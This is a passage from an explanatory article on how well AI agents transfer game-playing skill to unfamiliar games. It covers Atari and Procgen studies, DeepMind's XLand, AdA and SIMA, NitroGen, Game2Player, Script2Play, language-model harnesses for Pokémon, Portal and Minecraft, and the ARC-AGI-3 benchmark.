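The joint model also had 26 times as much data, which could explain this result. Kim tried to separate the effect of variety from that of data quantity in a small follow-up with a fixed total of 100,000 frames. Models trained only on the maze game Amidar began to overfit somewhere between 12 and 24 layers. When frames from the shooting game Assault replaced half the Amidar data, predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers. Replacing half with Gopher helped much less. So variety can protect against memorising, at least in one pair of games, but this doesn't show that Assault taught the network anything about mazes.

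In the study's main result, policies recovered a median of 77% of the expert's margin over random play. Those policies came from the world models that Kim trained on single games, so the study does not show that a joint world model produces a good player.

Robotics has a similar trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), policies trained further on one task slightly outperformed those trained on several. But 16 separate single-task runs needed 2.9 times as many training updates as one joint run over 16 tasks to achieve similar improvements. A generalist may therefore need fewer updates than a set of specialists, even where it plays no better.

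Whether practice on one game helps with another also depends on the pair of games and on which of them the model practises. In an experiment reported in *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual tasks for training AI models, researchers trained a model on one game at a time and tested it on four. Most of the improvement was in the game it had practised. Practice on several other games substantially helped with FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, but practice on FrozenLake made the model worse at the number puzzle 2048. The researchers found that the worst declines of this kind happened because the model had learned a default strategy that worked in the first game but was wrong for the second.

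## Transfer to levels and games absent from training

A habit learned in one game can be wrong for another. For example, the model that practised FrozenLake then got worse at 2048. How well a trained network handles a new situation depends on how much it differs from those in training. Researchers have tested differences ranging from altered traffic on a familiar road to commercial games absent from training.

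### New versions and new levels of a familiar game

The Atari 2600 had switches for a game's mode and difficulty, so many cartridges contain several versions of one game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default versions of Freeway, H.E.R.O., Breakout and Space Invaders, then tested the same weights on other versions. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the versions differ in their traffic. DQN easily got the chicken across in the version it was trained on but hardly ever did in some of the others, although the controls and the goal were identical.

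Part of the problem was overfitting. Two standard remedies reduced it, namely dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. Networks trained this way did better on the unfamiliar versions, and with fine-tuning they could learn a new version faster than a network trained from scratch. So DQN could learn something reusable about Freeway, but ordinary training on a single version tended not to produce this.

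A cartridge has only a handful of versions, which makes it hard to tell how much variety would be enough. Procgen, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 16 game-like environments whose levels come from a generator, so researchers can train on as many levels as they like and test on fresh ones. The quantity of interest is

generalisation gap = score on training levels − score on new levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on small sets overfitted in almost every environment. In some environments, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Larger networks generalised better. Beyond a certain number of levels, enlarging the training set often raised scores on the training levels too.

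Training on ten thousand levels of one game gives an agent a lot of practice for new levels of that game. But as Luo and colleagues point out, a different game can change what the buttons do and what the player is trying to achieve, so success on held-out levels does not establish transfer between games.

### XLand and AdA: adapting without new weights

DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), varies the goal as well as the layout. Software generates a 3D landscape, places objects and other players in it, and sets goals such as standing near a particular sphere or keeping an opponent in view. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 of these games in 4,000 landscapes. It excluded some well-known games, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and the agents could take part in those without further training. They received each goal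 as an input, so they only had to work out how to achieve it.

The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, also had to discover some of the rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a later version of XLand in which objects can change when they touch, and the agent may not be told what each combination does. For example, the goal might be to hold a black cube when the room has none. On the first trial, the agent pushes a yellow sphere against a purple pyramid and both vanish, which makes the task impossible until the room resets. On the second trial, it tries another pair and gets the cube, and on the third it goes straight to that pair.

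AdA's weights don't change during the trials, so its improvement from one trial to the next comes entirely from its memory. Its network is a transformer with a memory of past observations, actions and rewards, which it keeps when the room resets.

AdA learned to use its memory this way through training. DeepMind gave it several trials at each task and used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward across those trials. Experimenting in the first trial can increase that total if it leads to quick success later, so training favours weights that explore first and then exploit what they find. AdA met a huge range of tasks, so memorising the answer to any one of them was of little use. Training also concentrated on tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, because it could learn little from tasks it always solved or always failed.

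On 30 hand-designed tasks absent from training, AdA improved over a few trials about as fast as human players did. A larger pool of training tasks and a longer memory both helped. This adaptation is much faster than fine-tuning, and it covers hidden rules as well as new layouts. But all of XLand's tasks share the same physics, controls and kinds of object, and every hidden rule has the same form, in which two things touch and become a third. AdA had trained on millions of cases of this form, and a commercial game may have kinds of rules that were absent from its training.

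### SIMA and SIMA 2: following instructions in unseen worlds

Commercial games differ much more from each other than XLand's tasks do. DeepMind's first SIMA agent, described in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), learned to follow written instructions in commercial 3D games and research environments. It trained mainly by imitating recordings of people, and its tasks were short, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. To test transfer, DeepMind trained agents while omitting one game at a time. On average, they did nearly as well in the omitted game as agents trained on that game alone.

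The specialists in that comparison were not especially good. Even in *No Man's Sky*, a game included in its training, SIMA completed 34% of the tasks, while human players completed 60%. The human figure suggests that some of the instructions were difficult or ambiguous.

SIMA 2 replaced the first SIMA's network with a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. DeepMind fine-tuned it on recordings of human play labelled with instructions, some written by people and some by Gemini, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check whether the agent had succeeded. Because the agent plays through the screen, keyboard and mouse, it needs no special interface for a new game. It can also reason in words before acting and talk to the user about what it is doing. On its training games it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA, but less often than human players.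 It also outperformed the first SIMA in two games kept out of training, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft.

According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent could also complete tasks in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates explorable scenes. These worlds look unlike any of its training games, so its success there is good evidence that it did not rely on recognising particular graphics. The tasks still mostly involved moving around and interacting with things, which most of its training games also required.

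SIMA 2 can also improve through practice in a new world. Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and a Gemini model scores the attempts. DeepMind then trains the next version of the agent on this experience, without new human recordings, and that version succeeds at some tasks its predecessor failed. Its score is no longer zero-shot, because it was trained on experience from that world. Unlike AdA, SIMA 2 learns here by changing its weights. Its memory within a game is short, because a longer one would slow its reactions.

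### NitroGen: learning from controllers on the screen

Recordings of people playing with instructions are expensive, and most online videos don't show which buttons the player pressed. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found a large set of videos that do. Some players, originally mostly speedrunners, show a small picture of a gamepad in the corner of their videos, and each button lights up as they press it.

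NitroGen's developers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and recovered the actions in three steps:

1. Software compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers, finds the best match and crops that part of the screen.
2. A network looks at pairs of successive crops and reads off which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. It learned to do this from 8 million artificial examples, made by pasting controllers in known positions onto game footage.
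3. A filter keeps only stretches in which the player is doing something at least half of the time. Without it, the trained agent pressed nothing too often.

In tests on recordings with known inputs, the second step read 96% of button states correctly. It was somewhat less accurate on joysticks, with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect fit). About 40,000 hours of video remained, covering more than 1,000 games. The developers then masked the controller picture in every video to keep the agent from learning to copy the buttons off the screen instead of learning to play.

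Coverage is uneven across games. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together account for more than a third of the total, and action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours. NitroGen is a network of about 500 million weights that takes in a single frame and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. It can't follow instructions or make long plans.

Without fine-tuning, NitroGen completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games. It did about as well in games that generate new levels as in games with fixed ones, a better result than Procgen's small training sets would suggest. But NitroGen may have trained on videos of the same places it was tested in, so this was not a test on unseen games.

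The widely quoted claim of "up to 52% relative improvement" comes from a different experiment. Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all the games except one, then fine-tuned it on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and had the same recordings and computing budget for that game. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a dungeon game seen from above at an angle.

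The 52% improvement is relative to the success rate of the network trained from scratch. If that rate was 40%, the other network succeeded about 61% of the time, but if it was 10%, the other network succeeded only about 15% of the time. The figure also does not measure zero-shot play, because both networks had trained on up to 30 hours of the new game.

Across different amounts of data, the average improvement was 25% in the role-playing game and 10% in the dungeon game, whose look and mechanics were rarer in the training videos. The 52% improvement was the best result, for combat tasks in the role-playing game with 30 hours of data. Navigation tasks in that game improved by 25%, but tasks that depended on its own mechanics improved by only 5%. An agent trained on videos of a thousand games therefore seems to start with some ability to fight and navigate, but to learn a new game's own mechanics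 almost from scratch.

### More hours or more worlds?

If broad training helps with new games, developers need to know whether to collect more hours of play from the same games or fewer hours from more games. In *Scaling in Games* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained existing models further on up to 1,600 hours of human play from 80 games. One of the agents, GameScaling-9B, has 9 billion weights.

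Training data from many games is easier to combine if all the games use the same controls. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a model that plays every game through keyboard and mouse actions. The model was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, including about 20,000 hours of play. Game-specific commands gave better results with little data, but results with keyboard and mouse actions improved more as data from other games was added, since "press W" can mean the same thing in hundreds of games, unlike "go to the nearest tree".

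A much smaller experiment in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compared variety with quantity more directly. Its networks learned to predict the next frame of a game and trained on between 2 and 20 games. One network trained on two recordings from each of 20 games, and another trained on roughly the same amount of data from all the recordings of 4 games. After a little practice on five held-out games, the first predicted 34.0% of frames exactly and the second 29.2%. The difference is suggestive at best, because the experiment used one training run per configuration and its researchers had developed the practice procedure while looking at these same five games.

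*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these systems on five unfamiliar 3D games from OmniGameArena, a benchmark of Unreal Engine 5 games. The agents had to follow instructions, and the game paused while they chose each action. The maximum score is 1.

| System | Gameplay used in training | Mean score on the five games |
|---|---|---|
| Open-P2P | over 8,300 hours, human | 0.037 |
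| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, human | 0.064 |
| GameScaling-9B, from *Scaling in Games* | 1,600 hours, human | 0.361 |
| Script2Play, Liu and colleagues' own system | 150 hours, scripted | 0.640 |

Hours of play don't predict the ranking. On the three games for which Liu and colleagues give a random-play score, random play averaged 0.032, Open-P2P 0.029 and NitroGen 0.060. Open-P2P comes from *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, whose summary reports human-level play in 3D games, so what it learned there helped little on these three games.

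The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because it can't read the instructions and outputs gamepad actions. The systems also differ in size and in the models they started from. Size may matter a good deal, since a GameScaling model with 2 billion weights averaged only 0.135. GameScaling-9B's scores varied widely between games. It scored 0.780 in a game about shooting monsters, but about 0.08 in both an obstacle run and a game of surviving on a hazardous platform. Random play scores 0.088 in the survival game.

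### Game2Player: 518 browser games

To get varied training material, *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically converts existing browser games. An AI coding agent, the Builder, finds the variables that record what is happening in a downloaded game and writes tasks with checks for progress and success. Two AI players then try every task. One writes a program that plays in real time, using information a person could see on the screen. The other is a vision-language model that looks at screenshots and writes a short reason for each action. When the environment seems to have caused a failure, the players report it, and the Builder checks the recording before making a repair.

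In one game, for instance, progress stuck at 0.9 after a letter fell off the screen. Without the players' reports, all nine of that game's tasks would have been wrong. Even with these checks, 28% of the tasks in a 20-game audit contained errors when the weaker of two models was the Builder. People reviewed all the tasks in the final test set and found no errors.

The process produced 568 games. Jiang and colleagues kept 50 of them as a test set, PlayerBench, and fine-tuned small open models on 307 hours of play from the other 518. They gave extra weight in training to the last few actions before each gain in progress, because most of a recording is waiting, wandering or recovering from mistakes.

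They also tested on GameWorld, a benchmark of 34 browser games and 170 tasks that shares no games with the training set. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, built it independently, with genres from platform games to puzzles. Both benchmarks measure progress, which gives partial credit for getting some of the way through a task:

| Player | PlayerBench | GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before this training | 14.3% | 30.0% |
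| Game2Player-9B, the same model after it | 31.2% | 53.1% |
| GameScaling-9B | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| People | 69.4% | 82.6% |

This is a large improvement on games absent from the training set, and the GameWorld result is more convincing than the PlayerBench one. PlayerBench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so its games could share patterns of task design that the model had learned, a problem GameWorld can't have. On GameWorld, the trained model also outperformed some much larger general-purpose models, though the best of those still did better.

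GameScaling-9B did far better than NitroGen in OmniGameArena's 3D games, but on browser games it scored below Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of about the same size with no special game training. Its training may have prepared it for 3D worlds but not for browser games. Jiang and colleagues also had to adapt its harness to their games, which may have lowered its scores.

The human scores on PlayerBench come from 15 people playing each game for the first time, and those on GameWorld come from an expert player. All the people played in real time, whereas the games paused for the models. Progress is also a more lenient measure than task completion. Game2Player-9B completed 15.0% of PlayerBench tasks and 29.4% of GameWorld tasks, compared with 51.8% and 77.1% for people.

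GameWorld has no games in common with the Game2Player recordings, but it includes 2048, Minesweeper and Pac-Man, and the model that Jiang and colleagues started from had very probably been trained on text about all three. The gain from 30.0% to 53.1% is still informative, because the model had already been trained on that text before the new training began.

### What carries over

Much of the gain in Game2Player came from better control over when to press keys and for how long, which is useful in almost any action game. In the held-out platform game *Give Up*, success depends on how long the player holds down a key. The smaller model, with 4 billion weights, specified a duration on 1% of its key presses before training and 47% afterward, and its progress rose from 12.3% to 92.5%. In a held-out bowling game, the untrained model mostly alternated between left and right and destroyed two bricks.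 The trained model held keys for set times, waited to follow the ball and destroyed 39.

Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the test. The recordings from the screenshot-reading player made up only 12% of the training examples, but they helped more on PlayerBench than all the recordings from the programs did. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the player's recordings having the same format as the test. On GameWorld, the programs' recordings helped more because their key presses were precisely timed.

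Reasoning also contributed, in a way that simple transfer of habits can't explain. Letting the 9-billion-weight model reason before each move added 1.3 points to its GameWorld score before training and 19.2 after. With reasoning turned off, the trained model's lead over the original shrank from 23 points to about 5. Plausibly, the original model could often work out a sensible plan but couldn't carry it out, and training improved its control enough for planning to help.

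Script2Play offers the clearest evidence on which skills transfer, because its developers removed them one at a time. An AI coding agent generated 41 small games in Roblox, an online game-building platform, along with scripted players that had access to the exact positions of everything. A vision-language model then learned to imitate the scripts from the screen alone. For this test, Liu and colleagues trained separate versions on different categories of generated game and tried them on three of the OmniGameArena games, each of which mainly called for one category of skill:

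| Trained on | Shooting monsters | Obstacle run | Surviving hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Traversal | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and traversal | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random play) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

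A version that had never practised combat scored zero at shooting monsters, no matter how much it had practised running and dodging. The pattern was nearly the same in the other two games. Skills transferred easily to a new game with new graphics and a different engine, but only when the model had already practised that kind of skill. Adding traversal practice made the model worse at the survival game, because it kept moving forward and fell off.

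Script2Play's developers chose its mixture of training games after surveying popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks, so they had a good idea of which skills a test would need. Its high score therefore shows that practised skills can transfer to a new setting, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would cope with a game whose demands nobody had foreseen. A version built on an older model and trained only on Minecraft scored 45.9% on Minecraft tasks and just 0.028 on the five OmniGameArena games.

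Skills that extend over many steps transferred less well. Script2Play chooses each action from a single frame, so it can't remember where it has already looked. In zero-shot tests on the shooting game *Doom*, it scored higher than Game-TARS at defending a line against approaching enemies (22.9 points to 15.2), but lower on a map where it had to search for enemies, health and ammunition (4.1 to 10.0). *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a paper on a Minecraft agent, similarly states that policies trained on many games often lose precision and long-term reliability.

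Object use transfers only partly. Clicking, dragging and picking things up are part of the interface, and Game2Player's smaller model could build towers in an unseen strategy game and drag a knight across the cards of an unseen card game. What an object does depends more on the individual game, and NitroGen's advantage nearly disappeared on tasks that required knowing this.

There is least evidence that agents can reason about new rules, mainly because most of these tests supply the rules. GameWorld's prompts describe each game's rules and controls, and PlayerBench's harness explains what every key does. AdA inferred hidden rules, but only of one familiar form. The frame-predicting networks trained on up to 20 games were not given the rules, and none of them predicted more than 3% of frames exactly in a new game before practising on it. After practice on 1,000 recorded steps, the network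 trained on the most games predicted 35.3% of frames exactly, compared with 26.8% for the one trained on two games. The broader training helped only after the network had some data from the new game, so an agent that starts without instructions, as in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, first has to collect that data itself.

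## General-purpose language models as game players

Game2Player's developers trained a general-purpose model further on hundreds of browser games. Others connect a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon to a game without further training. These models were trained on a large part of the internet, including walkthroughs and strategy guides for famous games, so they can start with a good deal of knowledge about a game but little or no practice at it. How far they get depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects them to the game.

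### From screenshot to button press

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly simple harness. On each turn, the harness sends the model a description of the game and its controls, the current frame and a few clips of earlier play. The model writes a short thought followed by one to ten actions, such as "left" or "fire". The harness carries these out at ten actions per second, collects the resulting frames and starts the next turn. The game is paused while the model computes.

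The model's only record of earlier turns is what the harness sends back to it. By default, AtariBench supplies the last three turns, plus the last three in which the score changed or the player lost a life. Fu and colleagues also tried sending the whole history, which can take more than 100,000 tokens a turn, compared with about 5,000 by default. With that much history, models often got stuck repeating an old sequence of actions, whatever the new frames showed.

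Many harnesses also let the model write notes to itself. One of them, in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), connects a language model to a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. The model can keep a strategic note of up to 1,200 characters, and the harness shows it the notes on its last four actions. The model plays from text alone. It receives a description of its cards, its enemies and what they are about to do, followed by a numbered list of legal moves. The median game takes 395 decisions.

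### What the harness contributes

These aids reduce the skills the model needs to play. If it gets a written description, it doesn't have to read the screen, and if it gets a list of legal moves, it doesn't have to work out what the rules allow. With route-finding software, it doesn't have to plan its own path. Some harnesses, such as the one in *AgenticSTS* (2026), also supply strategic advice.

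Even one line of text can affect how well a model plays. In Breakout, after the player loses a ball, the screen can show no ball until the player serves a new one. A model that fails to infer this from the picture may do nothing useful for the rest of the run. AtariBench's harness states in text that a life was lost.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, measured how much one such aid helped, though for a network trained specially on Slay the Spire 2. The game software had been giving this network the results of some calculations that a player could have made from what was visible, such as how much damage each card would do after every bonus and penalty. When the researchers removed these figures, the network at first lost almost every game. After further training it won 49.0% of games, while an otherwise identical network that still had the figures won 57.3%.

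In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on a livestream called *Gemini Plays Pokémon*. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on *Pokémon Crystal*, a very similar game, and the model didn't reach the first checkpoint. In that test it had only the raw picture, a basic description of the controls and objectives, and a scratchpad for its notes. The livestream's harness gave it tools for finding routes and managing memory, and hints about the game. The developer also changed the harness several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions.

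The early models had trouble with basic tasks. In a *Zelda* game, every model Zhang and colleagues tested located the door at the bottom of the room, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing. In *Pokémon Crystal*, GPT-4o soon forgot it was supposed to deliver a package. In a practice exercise, the two best models clicked on all ten targets, but neither could drag a marker along more than one of ten paths. One of the researchers finished all the practice games through the same interface, so the interface wasn't the obstacle. Across VideoGameBench's ten test games, the best models completed an average of 0.48% of each game.

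Newer models have completed Pokémon games. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, attribute much of this to harnesses that read the game's memory directly. The harness for *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, for instance, looked up which squares the player could walk on, so the model didn't have to tell walls from paths by looking. Results on ARC-AGI-3 may also depend on the harness, since models have been tested with two different ones.

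### One run through Portal

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens linked doorways on distant surfaces. An AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up the run, which took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Using the model would have cost $571 at list prices.

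The game stayed paused while the model computed its next inputs. Without the pauses, the video lasts about two hours, so the model made roughly one call every two seconds of play. It received screenshots and its character's position, so it didn't have to work out its location from the images. It still had to understand the rooms and plan a way through them, which no model in VideoGameBench came close to doing a year earlier.

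CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark, which seems right, since it is a single playthrough and solutions to *Portal*'s puzzles have been online since 2007. The run does show that a general-purpose model can get through a long 3D game when it has as much time as it needs for each move.

### Two attempts at Minecraft

Beating Minecraft means killing the Ender Dragon. The player has to make equipment, collect blaze rods in a dangerous dimension called the Nether, and collect ender pearls from creatures called Endermen. The player then makes the rods and pearls into Eyes of Ender and uses them to find and open an underground portal to the dragon.

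The evaluation company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours in September 2026. The model worked directly through the computer's interface, as a human player would, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026). Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) reports that it built a semi-automatic blaze farm and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls. Vals AI said that no AI system had got further in the game. Then the model put its valuables in a chest, and an exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest and the bed that set where the character would reappear after dying. The model spent much of the next several hours growing potatoes, and it never reached the game's dragon.

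This behaviour isn't evidence of emotion, as Infobae notes, though headlines described the model as defeated. The model's notes do show that it had trouble seeing. It wrote that a tall green thing ahead was sugar cane, not a creeper, and that it shouldn't waste another night chasing dark pink pixels, which were pigs.

In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu) reported that four agents, all using the same Google model, killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each agent wrote short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. The agents never saw the screen. One program might make a character walk to a given point and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. A player doing the same from the screen has to find the ore, steer towards it, aim at each block and hold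 down a button until it breaks.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Vals AI's test | Gemini 4 Argon, Faldor and colleagues' run |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | the picture on the screen | text, with exact positions of blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock |
| How it acted | ordinary computer controls | programs, with commands for digging, crafting and attacking |
| Finding a route | by eye | done by software |
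| Players | one | four, with a shared chat and shared notes |
| Time | 141 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Furthest point | some blaze rods and ender pearls | killed the dragon |

The programs gave the agents precision and speed that the model lacked. To find the portal, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their paths would cross. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room, which was more than a kilometre away. Another program ran in the background and kept a character afloat in water while the model was computing.

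Mineflayer supplied no strategy, however. The agents decided what to do and in what order, wrote all 2,783 of their programs themselves, and divided up the work without being told how. When one drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, it and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The third agent picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. GPT-6 Astra played alone, so it had no teammates to help it recover from its loss.

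The agents died 605 times during the run, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. They spent nearly 14 of the 27 hours on the dragon fight. Crystals on top of tall pillars were healing the dragon. Most Minecraft guides explain this, and Gemini 4 Argon had trained on a great deal of material about the game, but the team had fought the dragon for more than seven hours before one agent pointed it out and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing stacks of dirt.

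Faldor and colleagues mention that human players take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story. The team of agents took less time by the clock, but it used about 109 player-hours in total and played on Easy difficulty. The model use up to the win would cost about $520 at the introductory list price.

These two attempts are hard to compare because they differ in many ways, including the model used and the fact that one had three teammates. In a hobby project that Faldor and colleagues cite, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft commands. That model, with those commands, therefore needed neither a team nor the Easy setting. The interface is probably a large part of why these attempts succeeded and Vals AI's did not, and Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with keyboard and mouse remains much harder.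 Each of the two main attempts is a single run, so we don't know how often either setup would succeed.

### Short tasks without the aids

GameBoyWorlds tests how well models play games using only the screen and the buttons. Ashok and colleagues took ten Game Boy games from five series and wrote 50 short tasks for each, such as fishing for a Pokémon or using a bomb to activate a switch. The harness helps with planning but supplies no information from the game's memory. The model first acts as a supervisor and splits the task into smaller goals. It then acts as an executor and presses one button at a time. In its supervisor role, it also checks the result and gives hints after a failure.

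The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the 500 tasks. Results varied a lot by game. GPT-5 Mini completed 84% of the tasks in *Bomberman Pocket*, while no model got above 22% in the lowest-scoring game, a point-and-click detective game from the *Deja Vu* series. Models were fairly good with menus but much worse at walking up to a person or object and interacting with it, often because they misjudged where things were on the screen or lined up their character badly.

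This fits the view that successful runs have depended heavily on their harnesses, but it doesn't prove it. The three commercial models tested were small, fast versions, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. Ashok and colleagues also didn't take a harness that a model had used to finish a game and remove its aids one by one. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results on Pokémon come closer to such a test because the model stayed the same, although the game changed.

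### Knowing a game and learning one

When Ashok and colleagues asked GPT-5 how to get into Saffron City in *Pokémon Red*, it could already explain that the player can buy water from a department store's rooftop vending machine in another city and give it to the thirsty guards. A new human player has to discover this by exploring. A model that finishes the game may therefore have shown that it can carry out a plan it already had, which is useful but different from learning the game.

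Researchers have tried several ways of taking this advantage away. SpireBench, a benchmark based on the original *Slay the Spire*, renames every term in the game so that a model can't rely on advice it remembers about a card by name, though it might still recognise the card from its effects. AlRashed, Wang and Orabona invented a new card game for *Cards Against Contamination*. GameBoyWorlds uses two fan-made games that few people have written about, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*. Frontier models answered questions about how to progress through the official Pokémon games almost perfectly, but got less than 30% right for the fan-made ones.

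Ashok and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a more elaborate harness, with mapping and long-term memory but no privileged information, and had it play both kinds of game. In *Pokémon Red*, its first goal was to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town, before anything in the game had suggested this. It got its first Pokémon, won a battle, walked to the next city and collected a parcel for the professor. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon even though it already had one.

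In *Pokémon Brown*, the same system never got a first Pokémon. The professor is in the neighbouring town to the south, but the agent went in and out of houses in the starting town for its first 100 steps and then got stuck in a loop. It may have been looking for something it expected to find nearby because of *Pokémon Red*. The agent could move around and talk to people in both games, so the difference was mostly that it knew where to go in *Pokémon Red*. This is good evidence that, at least for this model, progress in *Pokémon Red* came mainly from prior knowledge.

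A model could make up for missing knowledge by learning from its own play. To test this, Ashok and colleagues let agents explore the first game in each series without rewards or instructions, then tested them on that game and another in the series. Their most successful method rewarded a small network for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, much as Agent57's novelty bonus did. A language model, Gemma 4, then used the most unusual stretches of play to write a guide that it could consult during the tasks. In *Deja Vu*, for example, it learned that inspecting an object requires clicking on an eye icon first.

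The guides raised Gemma 4's success in *Bomberman Pocket* from 72% to 88%, but they lowered it in several other games, and its average rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. In a second method, the model set itself tasks, attempted them and trained on the attempts it labelled successful. This lowered its average to 22.6%, probably because it often labelled failed attempts as successful. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and found little evidence that they improved with experience.

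### Compared with networks trained for one game

Agents like DQN are a useful comparison for language models because they started with no knowledge of a game and learned it through enormous amounts of practice. AtariBench covers 20 games, and for 16 of them Fu and colleagues found networks that other researchers had already trained on that game alone. These specialists ranked first in 14 of the 16 games, ahead of every vision-language model tested. The vision-language models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, beat random play overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the strongest.

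The game paused while the models computed, so slow computing did not hurt their play, but they still had to predict movement. In the shooting game Assault, an enemy shot can appear and hit the player within about 0.2 seconds. A model that orders ten actions at once cannot react for a full second, so it has to anticipate the shot or order fewer actions. Models often failed to identify which way an object was moving, and weaker ones sometimes followed old text in their history when it conflicted with the current picture.

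Specialists also lead in card games, where interpreting moving images isn't the problem. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) tested language models on written situations from *Hearthstone Battlegrounds*. GPT-6 Astra got 95% right when it had to apply the rules, but only 63% when it had to find a good play. TavernAgent, a specialist program built by other language-model agents, got 91% on the same play decisions, though it received the state of the game directly instead of a written description. The difference could be larger in real play, because a late turn can involve about a hundred operations and one bad decision can spoil the rest of the turn.

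In *Slay the Spire 2*, Chen and colleagues' specialist programs won 62% to 80% of games at the highest difficulty, depending on the character and on whether the program searched ahead. In Epoch AI's tests, which used a computer-use harness, the best general-purpose models won up to 35% of games on an earlier version. Those models did better than the typical player who uploads results, who wins 11% to 20% of games, but top players reportedly win at least 80%.

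The specialists' skill was narrow. Each trained on a single character for 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions. When Chen and colleagues had the network for one character play as another, under the same rules and against many of the same enemies, it won none of its 192 games.

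## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

GPT-5 could explain how to get past the guards in *Pokémon Red* before it had played, so a famous game is a poor test of whether a model can learn a new one. To avoid this problem, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, set up its own small game studio. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 original games. People and models playing them have to find out for themselves how each game works and what counts as winning.

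### Starting without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The grid changes only after the player makes a move. Each game uses up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody tells the player what they do. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. Models also get a prompt to try to win the game, without instructions on how.

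In the game ar25, for example, the first level is about mirrored movement. A player who works that out can finish the level, but in the second level the mirror's axis can move too. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to reproduce a target shown in the top left corner. The games have four-character codes for names because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed,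 considering two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 and keeps another 55 for its prize competition. The scores below are for the semi-private set unless stated otherwise.

### How moves become a score

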